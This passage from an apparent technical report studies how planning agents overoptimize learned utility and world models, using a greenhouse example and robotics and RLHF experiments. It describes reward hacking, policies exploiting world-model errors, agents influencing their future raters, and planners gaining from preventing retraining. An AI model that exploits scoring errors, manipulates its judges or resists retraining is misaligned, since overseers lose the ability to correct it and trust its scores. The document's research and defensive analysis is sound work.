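The penalty can fail because ensemble members can share an error. Suppose four copies of the greenhouse model all learned a straight line and score 38 °C at 9.4, 9.5, 9.5 and 9.6. Their standard deviation is 0.07, so even with λ = 3 the penalty is only 0.2 points, though the error is 7.5. Four more flexible models might give 3, 6, 9 and 10. Their average is 7 and their standard deviation 2.7, so with λ = 1 the hot greenhouse would score 4.3 and rank below 26 °C. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models for language models reduced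 overoptimization but didn't eliminate it, since every member made some of the same mistakes. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in their final training. A builder should therefore vary the architecture and the data as well as the random starting point.

### Two constraints from robotics

Robots often come with a policy that works most of the time, and the planner can use this policy as a natural reference. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves such a policy in charge and lets a planner take over briefly when the policy fails. A value function, trained on 200 recorded attempts at each task, estimates how close the policy is to finishing. If the estimate suggests that the policy is no longer making progress, the planner searches for a correction.

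The search starts from the policy's own proposed actions and varies them only in directions that were common in the recorded data. In one set-up, a plan of ten six-dimensional actions has 60 numbers. The planner searches only 13 directions, which account for 98% of the recorded variation. It carries out a few steps of the best plan, then returns control to the policy. Because the value function estimates success under the existing policy, the planner looks for states that the policy can handle, which tend to be familiar.

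Over 3,000 simulated trials, the planner turned 369 failures into successes and 102 successes into failures. When Crosby and colleagues replaced the data-based variations with generic smooth noise, the success rate on four of the tasks fell from 80.9% to 76.2%. Two methods that used the same recordings to train a replacement policy succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with 65% for the original policy. The constraint didn't stop every exploit. On a task with a thin wine bottle, the world model sometimes predicted a grasp that didn't happen, and the robot knocked the bottle over.

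Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, train a robot's policy inside a video world model. The policy does no planning when it acts. A classifier determines from the predicted frames whether the task has succeeded. Over a long rollout, the video can drift into showing a success that wouldn't happen in reality, and training then reinforces whatever led to it. So they start some of the imagined rollouts from recorded frames just before the moments at which the policy tends to fail. In the greenhouse, this would mean starting from a recorded 25 °C at noon on a sunny day, when the decision about the vents matters, instead of imagining the whole morning first.

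| Test | Existing policy | With the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Crosby and colleagues, ten simulated tasks | 72.6% | 81.5% |
| Crosby and colleagues, real arm opening a lunchbox | 40% | 60% |
| Jiang and colleagues, simulated tasks, weak starting policy | 40.5% | 69.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues, simulated tasks, strong starting policy | 88.1% | 96.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues, three tasks on a precise real arm | 51.1% | 80.0% |
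| Jiang and colleagues, three tasks on a less precise real arm | 15.5% | 28.9% |

Short rollouts explain only a small part of the WoVR results. When rollouts did not start near critical moments, average success on two groups of simulated tasks fell from 82.5% to 79.7%. Updating the world model with the improved policy's own attempts made a larger difference, about five points. Jiang and colleagues chose the starting moments for each task based on when the original policy usually ran into trouble, and a new policy may fail at other points.

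### Good plans that the constraints exclude

A constraint that keeps the agent away from 38 °C also keeps it away from good ideas that nobody has tried. The ensemble penalty with λ = 3 nearly eliminated false winners among the 1,000 plans, but if one of the unfamiliar plans were really five points better than everything else, the agent would reject it about 70% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation. They expect their method to perform somewhat above human level without catastrophes, and say they have no way to reach the best possible performance. That seems a good tradeoff for a greenhouse. It is less attractive for finding a cure that no one has thought of, because then every successful plan is unusual. A builder with such a task can use the constraint to sort plans instead of discarding them, and show the user any plan that scores very well but that the penalty would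 reject.

### Whether to maximize a learned score at all

In the methods described so far, the builder sets up a search for high scores and then tries to limit it. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against setting up that search at all. If an agent aims to find the plan that a learned grader rates highest, a plan that gets the top rating through the grader's error fully meets that aim. A more capable agent finds more such plans, so the grader has to be right about every plan the agent could think of, and Turner doubts that anyone can build such a grader.

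Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One cares about working hard. The other cares about finding plans that a mental model of the mother would rate as hard work. The second child gains from any plan that tricks the model, but the first doesn't, because tricking the model isn't hard work. Turner wants AI systems to resemble the first child. Their judgement would still have flaws, but they would have no motive to look for those flaws.

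Critics replied that the first child also has to compare plans and will make errors in doing so. A child who considers enough plans and picks the one that looks best will suffer from the optimizer's curse, whatever its motives. Turner answers that caring about something doesn't require searching in this way. A person who cares about the tomatoes thinks of a few sensible plans, is suspicious of a bizarre one that looks wonderful, and avoids lines of thought likely to mislead, since a mistake would hurt the tomatoes.

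It is also unclear how to train such an agent. A builder can't install a concern for tomatoes directly and has to reinforce some behaviour using ratings or a model of them, so training still depends on a grader. Turner has argued that training on a reward doesn't generally make the reward the agent's aim. The CoinRun agents, which learned to run to the end of the level rather than to the coin, support that claim. They also show that the aim an agent acquires may not be the intended one.

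Turner's criticism clearly applies to the greenhouse agent, which is built to search for the highest score, but it is much less complete as a guide to building something else. The critics are right that selecting harder exposes more errors whatever the motive, and both sides could accept the practical advice to select less hard.

A related suggestion is to generate plans that are likely to be good, instead of searching for the plan with the highest score. Its supporters draw on the example of image generators. An early technique adjusted a picture until a classifier was as sure as possible that it showed a face, and the results were nightmarish. Modern generators learn what realistic pictures look like and use a text description to steer towards the right kind, so they produce convincing faces without making the picture as face-like as possible. A planner could similarly learn what realistic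 plans look like and sample from those that are probably good.

This method is similar to a KL penalty. Sampling from "realistic and probably good" plans means multiplying each plan's reference probability by the chance that it is good, and the KL solution multiplies the same reference probability by a factor based on the plan's score. So the method's results also depend on how strongly the builder conditions on goodness. If the greenhouse agent samples from ordinary plans that score at least 6, it ends at 26 °C 99.97% of the time. If it samples from those that score at least 9, it ends at 38 °C every time. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are heavy-tailed and independent, raising such a threshold eventually brings true utility back down to the average for ordinary plans.

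One critic of the comparison with images made the testable prediction that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would give poor or nightmarish results when steered towards faces. Faces are common in ordinary pictures, so a generator trained on those can produce a face while staying close to what it learned from. The critic expects plans to resemble the case without faces, because many good futures would look strange to us today.

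A defender of the method replied that the planning model can learn from its own plans, gradually widening the range of states it counts as realistic. People plan for unfamiliar futures in a similar way. But as the range widens, it includes more states that the grower has never rated, and the utility model will still score them.

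## Retraining the utility model as the world changes

When planning leads to states that the grower has never rated, the builder can ask for ratings of those states and retrain the utility model. In each round, the agent plans with its current utility model, and the builder collects states that the plans reached or that the world model predicted they would reach. The grower rates a sample of these states, and the builder retrains the utility model with the new ratings included. The agent then plans again with the retrained model.

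### An early experiment with frozen labels

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots using a reward model learned from human comparisons. While an agent practised, contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and the system kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far. In the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward.

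The researchers then tried collecting every comparison at the start of training. The agents did poorly. In *Pong*, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. A program with access to the true score labeled the comparisons in this test, so human error can't explain the result. Christiano, Leike and colleagues blame distribution shift. An agent visits different states as it learns, and a reward model trained on early play captures only part of the true reward.

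In their normal procedure, they asked for labels less often over time, halving the number of questions per step each time the number of steps doubled. This suits an agent learning a fixed game. A greenhouse gets new plants, new neighbours and new software, so its builder has less reason to expect the need for ratings to decline.

### Why the training states follow the planner

The earlier bound on the average error explains why the loop helps. If a share *w* of the training states comes from the current planner, no state's ratio of planned to training frequency can exceed 1/*w*. When half of the training states come from the planner, the average error on planned states is at most twice the average training error. This holds even if the planner goes to 38 °C, where the ratio used to be infinite. If the builder adds 100 new ratings to the grower's original 2,000, the limit is 21 times the average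 training error.

But retraining changes the scores, so the planner picks different plans, which the bound doesn't cover. Suppose the grower's true ratings fall steadily from 6.5 at 26 °C to 2 at 38 °C, but the retrained model's scores still rise with temperature until halfway between 26 °C and the lowest temperature with a bad rating.

| Round | Planned temperature | Utility model's score | Grower's rating | Gap |
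|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 °C | 9.5 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 32 °C | 8.0 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 29 °C | 7.25 | 5.4 | 1.9 |

The gap halves with each round, so the loop works here. The loop takes longer when there are many ways to go wrong, since the planner can move from an overheated greenhouse to a very humid one, then to one with too little fresh air. The greenhouse also has to get hot before the grower can rate it, unless the grower rates imagined states before deployment, as in ReQueST.

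### When the planner moves faster than the ratings

Suppose the agent carries out one complete plan each morning, starting at 20 °C. Every Monday the builder adds an hour to the planning horizon, and the highest-scoring plan is always to heat throughout. The grower's ratings take three weeks to arrive.

| Week | Planning horizon | Final temperature | Utility model's score | Grower's rating | Ratings that arrive |
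|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 26 °C | 6.5 | 6.5 | None |
| 2 | 3 hours | 29 °C | 7.25 | 5.4 | None |
| 3 | 4 hours | 32 °C | 8.0 | 4.25 | None |
| 4 | 5 hours | 35 °C | 8.75 | 3.1 | Those for 26 °C |

The ratings for 29 °C arrived in week 5, after three weeks of overheating. Those weeks scored 47 points lower in total than they would have if heating had stopped at 26 °C every morning. With a one-week delay, the overheating would have ended after week 2, and the loss would have been 8 points. Tripling the delay made the loss six times as large because the plans kept moving further from the rated range. The builder could have halved the 47-point loss by keeping the horizon at three hours until the ratings for three-hour plans arrived.

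A delay in rating states can also grow by itself. If the agent produces 100 new states a week and the grower rates 60 of them, oldest first, the newest rated state is four weeks old after ten weeks and eight weeks old after twenty. Rating a random 60 from each week's 100 takes the same effort and keeps the delay constant.

### Four rounds of retraining a reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this retraining loop with language models. In each round, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, used in place of human judges, compared pairs of answers that the latest language model had written to 1,000 instructions. A much smaller reward model learned from these comparisons, and the language model then learned to write answers that the smaller model scored highly.

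In the first round, the true score eventually fell below zero as training moved the language model further from its starting point. When each round restarted from the original model, the true score stayed positive at similar distances by the fourth round. Progress slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every version of the experiment.

Training on the comparisons from every round so far worked better than training on only the latest ones or on a fixed-size sample from all the rounds. By the fourth round, keeping everything meant having four times as much data, and the fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. So most of the advantage probably came from the amount of data.

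Starting each round from the original language model also helped. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model instead, it couldn't recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average true score didn't rise above zero in the last two rounds. A planner that searches from scratch doesn't carry over overoptimized behavior from earlier rounds, but one that relies on a learned policy to propose actions might. The greenhouse itself can't be restarted, though, so plants that overheated in June will still be there in July.

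### Retraining world models on the planner's own attempts

World models are easier to retrain than utility models because carrying out a plan reveals its outcome, but adding the planner's own attempts to the training data doesn't always help.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, studied gradient-based planners, which start with one action sequence instead of sampling many. The planner calculates how a small change to each action would affect the score, then adjusts all the actions accordingly. This is fast, but it tends to produce plans that succeed only in the world model's predictions.

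Researchers have tried two remedies. In Online World Modeling, a simulator carries out the planner's actions, and the world model trains on the actual results. In Adversarial World Modeling, a program makes the small changes to recorded states and actions that most increase the world model's prediction error, and the model learns to predict the original outcome despite them.

| Task | No remedy | Online | Adversarial | Sampling planner, no remedy |
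|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

Training on the planner's own trajectories, the online method, made no difference in two of the three tasks. Adversarial training helped in all three. It also helped in three other simulated tasks, where the researchers didn't test the online method. They think this is because a gradient-based planner needs scores that change smoothly as the actions change. Adversarial training made the scores smoother, while the extra trajectories hardly affected them.

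This result may be specific to gradient-based planners. Sommer and Schilling's planner and the WoVR robots both improved when their world models were trained on the planner's and robots' own attempts. So did the robot in *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026). Its policy practised inside a video world model that also predicted whether the task had succeeded. The researchers recorded the improved policy on the real robot, retrained the model's video and success predictions on the recordings, and then trained the policy again from its original version.

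| Real-robot task | Original policy | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

After the first round, the policy had learned to exploit a mistake in the world model by moving in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly. New recordings of this behaviour helped correct the mistake. Each result comes from only 30 trials, so the gains from the second round alone could be partly luck.

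Near misses were especially useful as training data. Leaving them out reduced the share of predicted videos that showed the correct outcome from 90–92% to 54–66%. Leaving out the success score reduced it to 68–80%.

In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on demonstrations and on a policy's own successes and failures. A second network, the critic, compared whole predicted videos with recordings of the same actions, and the world model learned to reduce the differences. The chance that a successful action sequence would rank above a failed one rose from 71% to 85%. More than half of this gain remained without the critic. On four real-robot tasks, policies that practised in the improved world model succeeded 20 percentage points more often than before practice, and 12 points more often than policies that practised in the original model.

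This was a single iteration of the loop, because the world model and reward model stayed frozen while the policy improved. Liu, Zhu and colleagues note that a changing policy may reach states the world model hasn't learned about, and suggest alternating updates to the policy and the world model.

### What carries over to utility models

Some of these methods should work for utility models too. A builder can collect near misses, such as a greenhouse one degree too warm, and keep old ratings when adding new ones.

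Adversarial training is harder to transfer to utility models. It would teach the model that almost identical states deserve almost identical scores. This is usually true, but a greenhouse that is fine at 1 °C has frost damage at −1 °C. Training on small changes to states at 26 °C also can't teach the model anything about states at 38 °C.

A simulator can correct a prediction but not a value judgement. World-VLA-Loop could retrain its score because a camera could show whether the cup was on the plate. A utility model for people's preferences needs a new judgement for every new kind of state, and the judges can be slow or mistaken.

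### When retraining is enough

Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* argues that retraining can handle distribution shift if no small group of decisions matters much. When conditions change, the system makes some bad decisions, people label them, and the system adapts. The total harm during this adjustment is small if each bad decision does little harm.

More formally, let *U*ₜ(*y*) be the expected utility if the system chooses *y* at step *t* and behaves ideally ever after. If *y*ₜ is its actual choice and *y*\*ₜ the ideal one, the total loss over *T* steps is

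Σ [*U*ₜ(*y*\*ₜ) − *U*ₜ(*y*ₜ)].

The losses add up in this way because the best utility available at step *t* + 1 equals the best utility still achievable after the choice at step *t*. If ρ is the most that one choice can matter and *k* is the number of steps before the system can learn from it, Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss over *T* steps below a constant times ρ*k*√*T*. The average loss per step then shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.

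For the greenhouse, suppose the agent makes one decision a day and the constant is 1.

| Most that one decision can cost | Delay before retraining | Limit on the average daily loss over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 week | 0.6 |
| 1,000 points | 1 week | 116 |
| 5 points | 5 years | 151 |

On a daily scale of 0 to 10, only the bound of 0.6 gives any assurance. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for simpler learning problems but not for neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. The argument also assumes that the labels are correct. Christiano uses the low-stakes setting to separate the problem of finding a good objective from that of distribution shift. Retraining on a bad objective would therefore only make the agent better at pursuing it. Even in this setting, thousands of small changes that nobody understands can do serious harm.

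Overoptimization remained after Wolf and colleagues' four rounds. This suggests that, at least for small reward models, existing techniques have not mostly solved the low-stakes problem, although one commenter on the essay thinks they have.

### Irreversible acts and late results

An agent can't learn from a mistake that ends its chance to do better. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. Most theoretical guarantees for learning agents avoid this case by assuming that good behaviour later can make up for any error. Some compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current position, so they count an agent as successful even if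 it is stuck with low reward forever.

When the agent reaches a state unlike any it has seen, Plaut and colleagues let it ask a mentor what to do. They assume that what the agent learns in one state applies to similar states. Under this and other standard assumptions, they prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and that its requests for help become rare. In the greenhouse, the agent would ask before first trying 28 °C.

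The guarantee takes much longer to become useful when states are complicated. If *n* numbers describe a state, the limit on the total shortfall grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Halving the average shortfall then takes 16 times as many steps when temperature is the only number, and about 4 million times as many when there are ten numbers. The mentor also has to be available immediately and know the right action, which is unlikely if the state is new to everyone.

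Results that take years to appear are a problem even when each decision has low stakes. Suppose the agent's fertilizer slowly makes the soil salty and yields drop after five years. The agent will have made 1,825 daily decisions before the first correction. Christiano accepts that some feedback takes years, and would settle for decisions that are as good as possible given what people can know at the time. In practice, judges would have to estimate the long-term effects now, which has all the problems of judging distant futures.

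### When the agent can influence its future judges

Retraining also lets an agent raise its score by changing what the judges will say. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier to do well in. A child who wants a high reward and knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" will ask the mother.

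A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change which reward function it expects to learn. The safest kind is uninfluenceable, meaning the reward function depends only on facts outside the agent's control. For example, if a child's parents always agree, asking either one only reveals what they already think.

A process can pass the test for rigging and still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to get the reward when the other side wins instead. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process isn't rigged on average. But the agent will make the switch because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

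Retraining affects a planner's incentives only if its plans or its value estimate extend beyond the next retraining. If the planner scores later steps with the utility model it expects to have by then, it gains from influencing the ratings used for retraining. If it scores every step with today's model, it may gain from preventing the retraining, since the retrained model would lead it to choose different actions. Ending both the plans and the value estimate before the next retraining removes these incentives from the planner itself.

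The builder can accidentally reintroduce incentives for a system to change its own inputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied algorithms that change the distribution of their inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its users or making them more predictable. In one test, a program predicted two random quantities, and the best prediction for both was zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict later. The program didn't learn to do this under ordinary training, because that training adjusted it only to reduce its current error.

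The program often did exploit it when the researchers trained several copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. This favored copies whose past predictions had made their present task easier. A builder who runs several greenhouse agents for a season and keeps the one with the highest ratings is selecting in the same way, and may end up keeping an agent that warmed its greenhouse so gradually that the grower got used to the heat.

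Krueger and colleagues tried moving each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had made. This worked in their simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, such as new evidence, so preventing all influence on their preferences isn't a good goal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compared eight ways to define what an AI system should aim for when it can affect people's preferences. Each either allowed influence that people wouldn't want or made the system too cautious.

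### Drift and concepts that no longer fit

The utility model can also drift without any incentive to cause it. Suppose the grower gets used to 28 °C and starts rating it 6.5 instead of 5.75. After retraining, the agent heats a little more, the grower adjusts again, and the process repeats. Each new utility model matches the latest ratings, so the builder sees nothing wrong. Keeping the old ratings slows this drift, but it also slows changes that the grower has good reasons for. Each season, the builder can ask the grower to re-rate some old recordings and explain any large differences.

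Sometimes the rater hasn't changed, but the concept behind the ratings no longer fits the world. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use the definition of death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unconsciousness and decay always followed. A police AI trained on that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Medicine had separated features that used to occur together, and people had to decide which of them mattered.

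Franklin and colleagues use the term "model splintering" for the separation of features that occurred together in the training data. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. They consider continual retraining essential for concept extrapolation, but more data of the old kind won't help. If every wolf in the training pictures stands on snow and every fox on grass, a classifier can get every picture right by telling white from green. More pictures like these would not correct the mistake, but a picture of a wolf on grass would expose it.

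A builder could apply the idea to the greenhouse by training several utility models that all fit the existing ratings but rely on different features. Suppose healthy plants in the old recordings were always green and fast-growing, and the grower introduces a fast-growing purple variety. A model that relies on colour will score the new plants low, while one that relies on growth will score them high. This disagreement is a reason to ask the grower which feature matters before the agent acts on either score.

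Franklin and colleagues' paper is a short conceptual introduction and doesn't test a method. The greenhouse version would miss any error that all the models share. The grower also may not have an answer ready. When doctors could first restart a stopped heart, the old definition of death didn't settle whether the patient had died, so people had to choose a new one.

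## Testing the utility model before extending the horizon

After a round of retraining, a builder wants to know whether the agent can now plan further ahead. The usual check is to hold back some ratings during training and see how well the utility model predicts them. In the greenhouse, this check covers temperatures from 12 to 26 °C and gives no information about 38 °C. A useful test must include states the planner chooses, and somebody must judge how those states turn out.

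### The test procedure

1. Score real states that the utility model hasn't seen. The builder trains on 1,800 of the grower's 2,000 ratings and compares the scores with the other 200. It is better to hold back whole weeks than random moments, because two moments an hour apart are almost the same state.
2. Score imagined versions of the same states. For each of the 200 moments, the builder starts the world model from the recording a few hours earlier, gives it the actions that followed, and scores its prediction. The grower's rating of the real moment is still the right answer.
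3. Score states that the planner selects. The grower rates the predicted outcomes without seeing the scores. If those outcomes look safe, the agent carries out the plans and the grower rates the results as well.
4. Lengthen the planning horizon by a small step, such as an hour, and repeat. For each plan, record the score it promised and the rating its outcome received.
5. Stop when the gap between the two grows by more than chance would explain, and return to the previous horizon.

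In the greenhouse, the gap is zero for two-hour plans and 1.9 points for three-hour plans. The test therefore stops at 29 °C and the agent never tries 38 °C.

If the gaps vary from plan to plan with a standard deviation of 1 point, 25 plans at each horizon are enough to detect a rise of about 0.6 points in the average gap. That is too few to reliably find rare disasters. If one plan in 100 kills the crop, 25 plans have a 78% chance of including no such plan. The builder would need about 300 harmless plans in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

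Counting how many predictions the world model makes in a row also helps, since each one builds on the errors of the last. A world model that predicts six hours at a time needs only four predictions for a 24-hour plan. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, makes this point and adds that a step limit in the settings doesn't show that predictions stay reliable up to that limit.

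Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, used a test that doesn't require the agent to act. They took an expert's next five actions from a demonstration of a robot task and mixed them with 100 random sequences. They scored each sequence by how close the world model predicted it would come to a later moment in the demonstration. The score passed if, on average, at most 10% of the random sequences ranked above the expert's.

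With five-step plans, the score passed only for targets up to five or ten steps away, depending on how the world model encoded images. The tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger didn't help, but planning all the way to the target extended the range to at least 20 steps. So a bad result at a short horizon doesn't always mean a longer one will be worse. But random sequences are easy to beat, and a planner will find much more misleading ones.

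### What each result means

To separate search error from the other two, the builder needs to score a plan known to work, such as the grower's own actions on a good day.

| Result | Most likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are wrong on held-back real states | Scoring error, even in familiar conditions | Better ratings or better training |
| Scores are right on real states and wrong on imagined versions of them | Prediction error, or a utility model that small flaws in the predictions can upset | A better world model, or training the utility model on imagined states |
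| The plan leads where the world model predicted, and the grower dislikes the result | Scoring error in unfamiliar states | Ratings of planned states |
| The plan leads somewhere else | Prediction error on the planner's actions | Recordings of the planner's own attempts |
| The known plan scores higher than the one the planner chose | Search error | More search, or a search that starts from known plans |
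| The known plan scores lower than a chosen plan that failed | Prediction or scoring error | Score the real outcomes of both plans to find out which |

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the known-plan test to simulated robots. On Push-T, the planner failed 20 of 64 tasks. In 17 of those failures, the known solution scored better than all 900 recorded candidates, so the planner would have chosen it if the search had found it.

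On MetaWorld, the planner failed 67 of 112 tasks, and in every failure some candidate scored at least as well as the known solution. Jia and colleagues call these scoring failures, though in this report's terms the fault was prediction error. On real outcomes, the score ranked a random success above a random failure 94% of the time. On predicted outcomes it did so only 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

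The diagnosis also indicated whether more search would help. With four times as many candidates, successes on a separate set of Push-T tasks rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On MetaWorld they fell from 45 to 43 out of 112, although the larger search nearly always found plans with better predicted scores. (With a second world model, MetaWorld successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.)

A builder should repeat the diagnosis after every update. When Jia and colleagues stored the Push-T world model's numbers less precisely, the share of failures they attributed to the search fell from 78% to 20%, and then to zero. The diagnosis isn't always necessary, though. In their experiments, trying two remedies and counting the successes led to the same choice as the diagnosis.

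### Two measures of the gap

Agrawal and colleagues defined the model-simulator gap in 2025 as

Δ = *L*_env − *L*_model.

*L*_model is the distance from the goal to the final state the world model predicts, and *L*_env is the distance from the goal to the final state the simulator reaches. A large positive gap (*L*_env − *L*_model) means the plan looked better than it was. On 50 new maze trajectories, the gap grew as a gradient-based planner refined its plans but stayed near zero for a planner that sampled its plans. The gap therefore depends on the planner as well as the world model, so a builder who changes either should measure it again.

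*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) proposes a measure for whole policies, the horizon-limited value gap:

Δ_H(π; *b*) = | *V*^π_(p̂,H)(*b*) − *V*^π_(P\*,H)(*b*) |.

Here *b* is the agent's estimate of the current state, and *V* is the total reward that policy π earns over the next *H* steps. The calculation uses the world model *p̂* for one value and the real world *P*\* for the other. The Shanghai team notes that this gap can grow as predictions leave the region the data covers.

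The gap can also grow simply because there are more steps to add up. If it is 4 points over ten hours and 7.2 points over 24, the error per hour has fallen from 0.4 to 0.3. The builder should divide the gap by *H* before comparing horizons. Recording the sign is also useful, because the absolute value hides whether the policy did better or worse than predicted.

Both measures have a more serious limitation, because a builder who uses the same learned score on both sides can't detect that the score is wrong. The gap between the score promised and the utility delivered can be split like this:

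*û*(*ŝ*) − *U*(*s′*) = [*û*(*ŝ*) − *û*(*s′*)] + [*û*(*s′*) − *U*(*s′*)].

The left-hand bracket is the model-simulator gap, written with scores instead of distances. In the earlier greenhouse example, the world model predicted 38 °C and the greenhouse reached 39 °C. The utility model scores 38 °C at 9.5 and 39 °C at 9.75, while the grower scores 39 °C at 1. The model-simulator gap is −0.25, so the plan seems to have turned out slightly better than predicted, but the scoring error is 8.75 points.

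A large gap doesn't prove that the agent chooses badly either, since an error that all the plans share doesn't change which plan it picks. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) studied two simulated tasks over 500 steps and found that a world model can rank policies correctly but still be of little use for checking how well they perform. It recommends testing ranking separately from calibration (whether the estimates are accurate).

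### Replacing one component at a time

It isn't always possible to identify the faulty component from a log of the agent's actions, however long the log is. Suppose the agent held the temperature at noon, and another action would have earned four more points. Perhaps a correct world model would have led the planner to choose that action, or perhaps the planner would have held the temperature anyway. The log is the same in both cases because it doesn't include the results of actions the agent never took.

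*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for plans of just two steps. In the worst case, any method that divides the blame using only such logs will be wrong by at least half of the loss on average, or two points in this example. The builder has to replace a component and run the test again.

| Component replaced | Replacement | What a large improvement indicates |
|---|---|---|
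| World model | A simulator, or the real results of the candidate plans | Prediction error |
| Utility model | The grower's own ratings of the candidates' outcomes | Scoring error |
| Search | A different planner, or a search that starts from known plans | Search error |

Replacing the planner requires no simulator or new ratings. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) splits a planner's failure rate into model error and search error. Model error is the lowest failure rate any planner could achieve with the same world model, score and computing budget, and search error is the rest. If the current planner fails 40% of the time and another fails 15% under the same conditions, search error accounts for at least 25 of the 40 percentage points. The other 15 could come from any of the three sources, because an even better planner might exist.

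When replacing a component doesn't help, the result is harder to interpret. *IMWM* (2026) replaced the learned predictor with the real environment and kept everything else the same. Success barely improved, and it fell on one task. This rules out prediction as the main problem, but the problem could still be the search or the score. *IMWM* attributes it to the search, partly because a planner that used the learned predictor but started its search from better points was more successful.

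Alrasheed and colleagues replaced two components at once, using the real simulator for prediction and scoring plans by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from their target positions. With five-step plans, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. At twenty steps, the learned world model did almost as well, at 40%. The distances were accurate, but they were the wrong thing to score. The robot needed an estimate of value instead, because it may have to move its gripper around an object before it can make any progress.

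Two faults can also hide each other. Replacing the score had already greatly improved planning on TwoRoom. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) found that perfect prediction lowered success there by 5 to 8 points when the planner kept the original straight-line score. With both perfect prediction and a better score, the planner solved every trial. A builder who had replaced only the world model might have concluded that the original model's predictions were fine.

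In *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm had to reach a target, and the planner's score used privileged position information. The arm still reached the target in only 10% of trials at the most generous tolerance, compared with 57% for random movements. The researchers suspect the world model was at fault, because the arm often started in the right direction and then drifted away, but they haven't proved it.

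The largest error isn't necessarily the one to fix. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the prediction error that a set of plans has in common from the error in the differences between them. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of world model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the smaller part led to a better ranking of the plans.

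### Good test results and failed plans

Suppose a planner can choose from 10,000 plans, and the utility model scores 99% of them correctly. The best of these 9,900 plans scores an 8. The other 100 plans overheat the greenhouse, but the utility model gives each of them a 9 where the grower would give a 2.

| Plans the planner compares | Chance that it chooses a wrongly scored plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
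| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

The average error is only 0.07 points. If the utility model had scored the same 100 plans 0 instead of 9, it would still be 99% accurate, but the planner would avoid those plans and do no harm. So the builder needs to know which plans the model scores wrongly and whether those scores are too high or too low.

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured how misleading the usual accuracy test can be. Their planner varied the actions of a policy copied from demonstrations and predicted the results with the true simulator, so prediction errors couldn't explain its failures. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, a utility model trained on 500 comparisons predicted 88% of held-out comparisons correctly, but its scores for the plans the planner was choosing between had a correlation of only 0.07 with the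 true results.

They suggest a simple test for this. Somebody compares 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans, and the builder counts the share *c* that the utility model puts in the same order. If scores and true results are normally distributed, the correlation is

ρ = sin(π(*c* − ½)).

A correlation of 0.07 corresponds to getting 52% of the pairs right. With 100 pairs, *c* has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test can identify a very good or very bad utility model, but usually not one in between.

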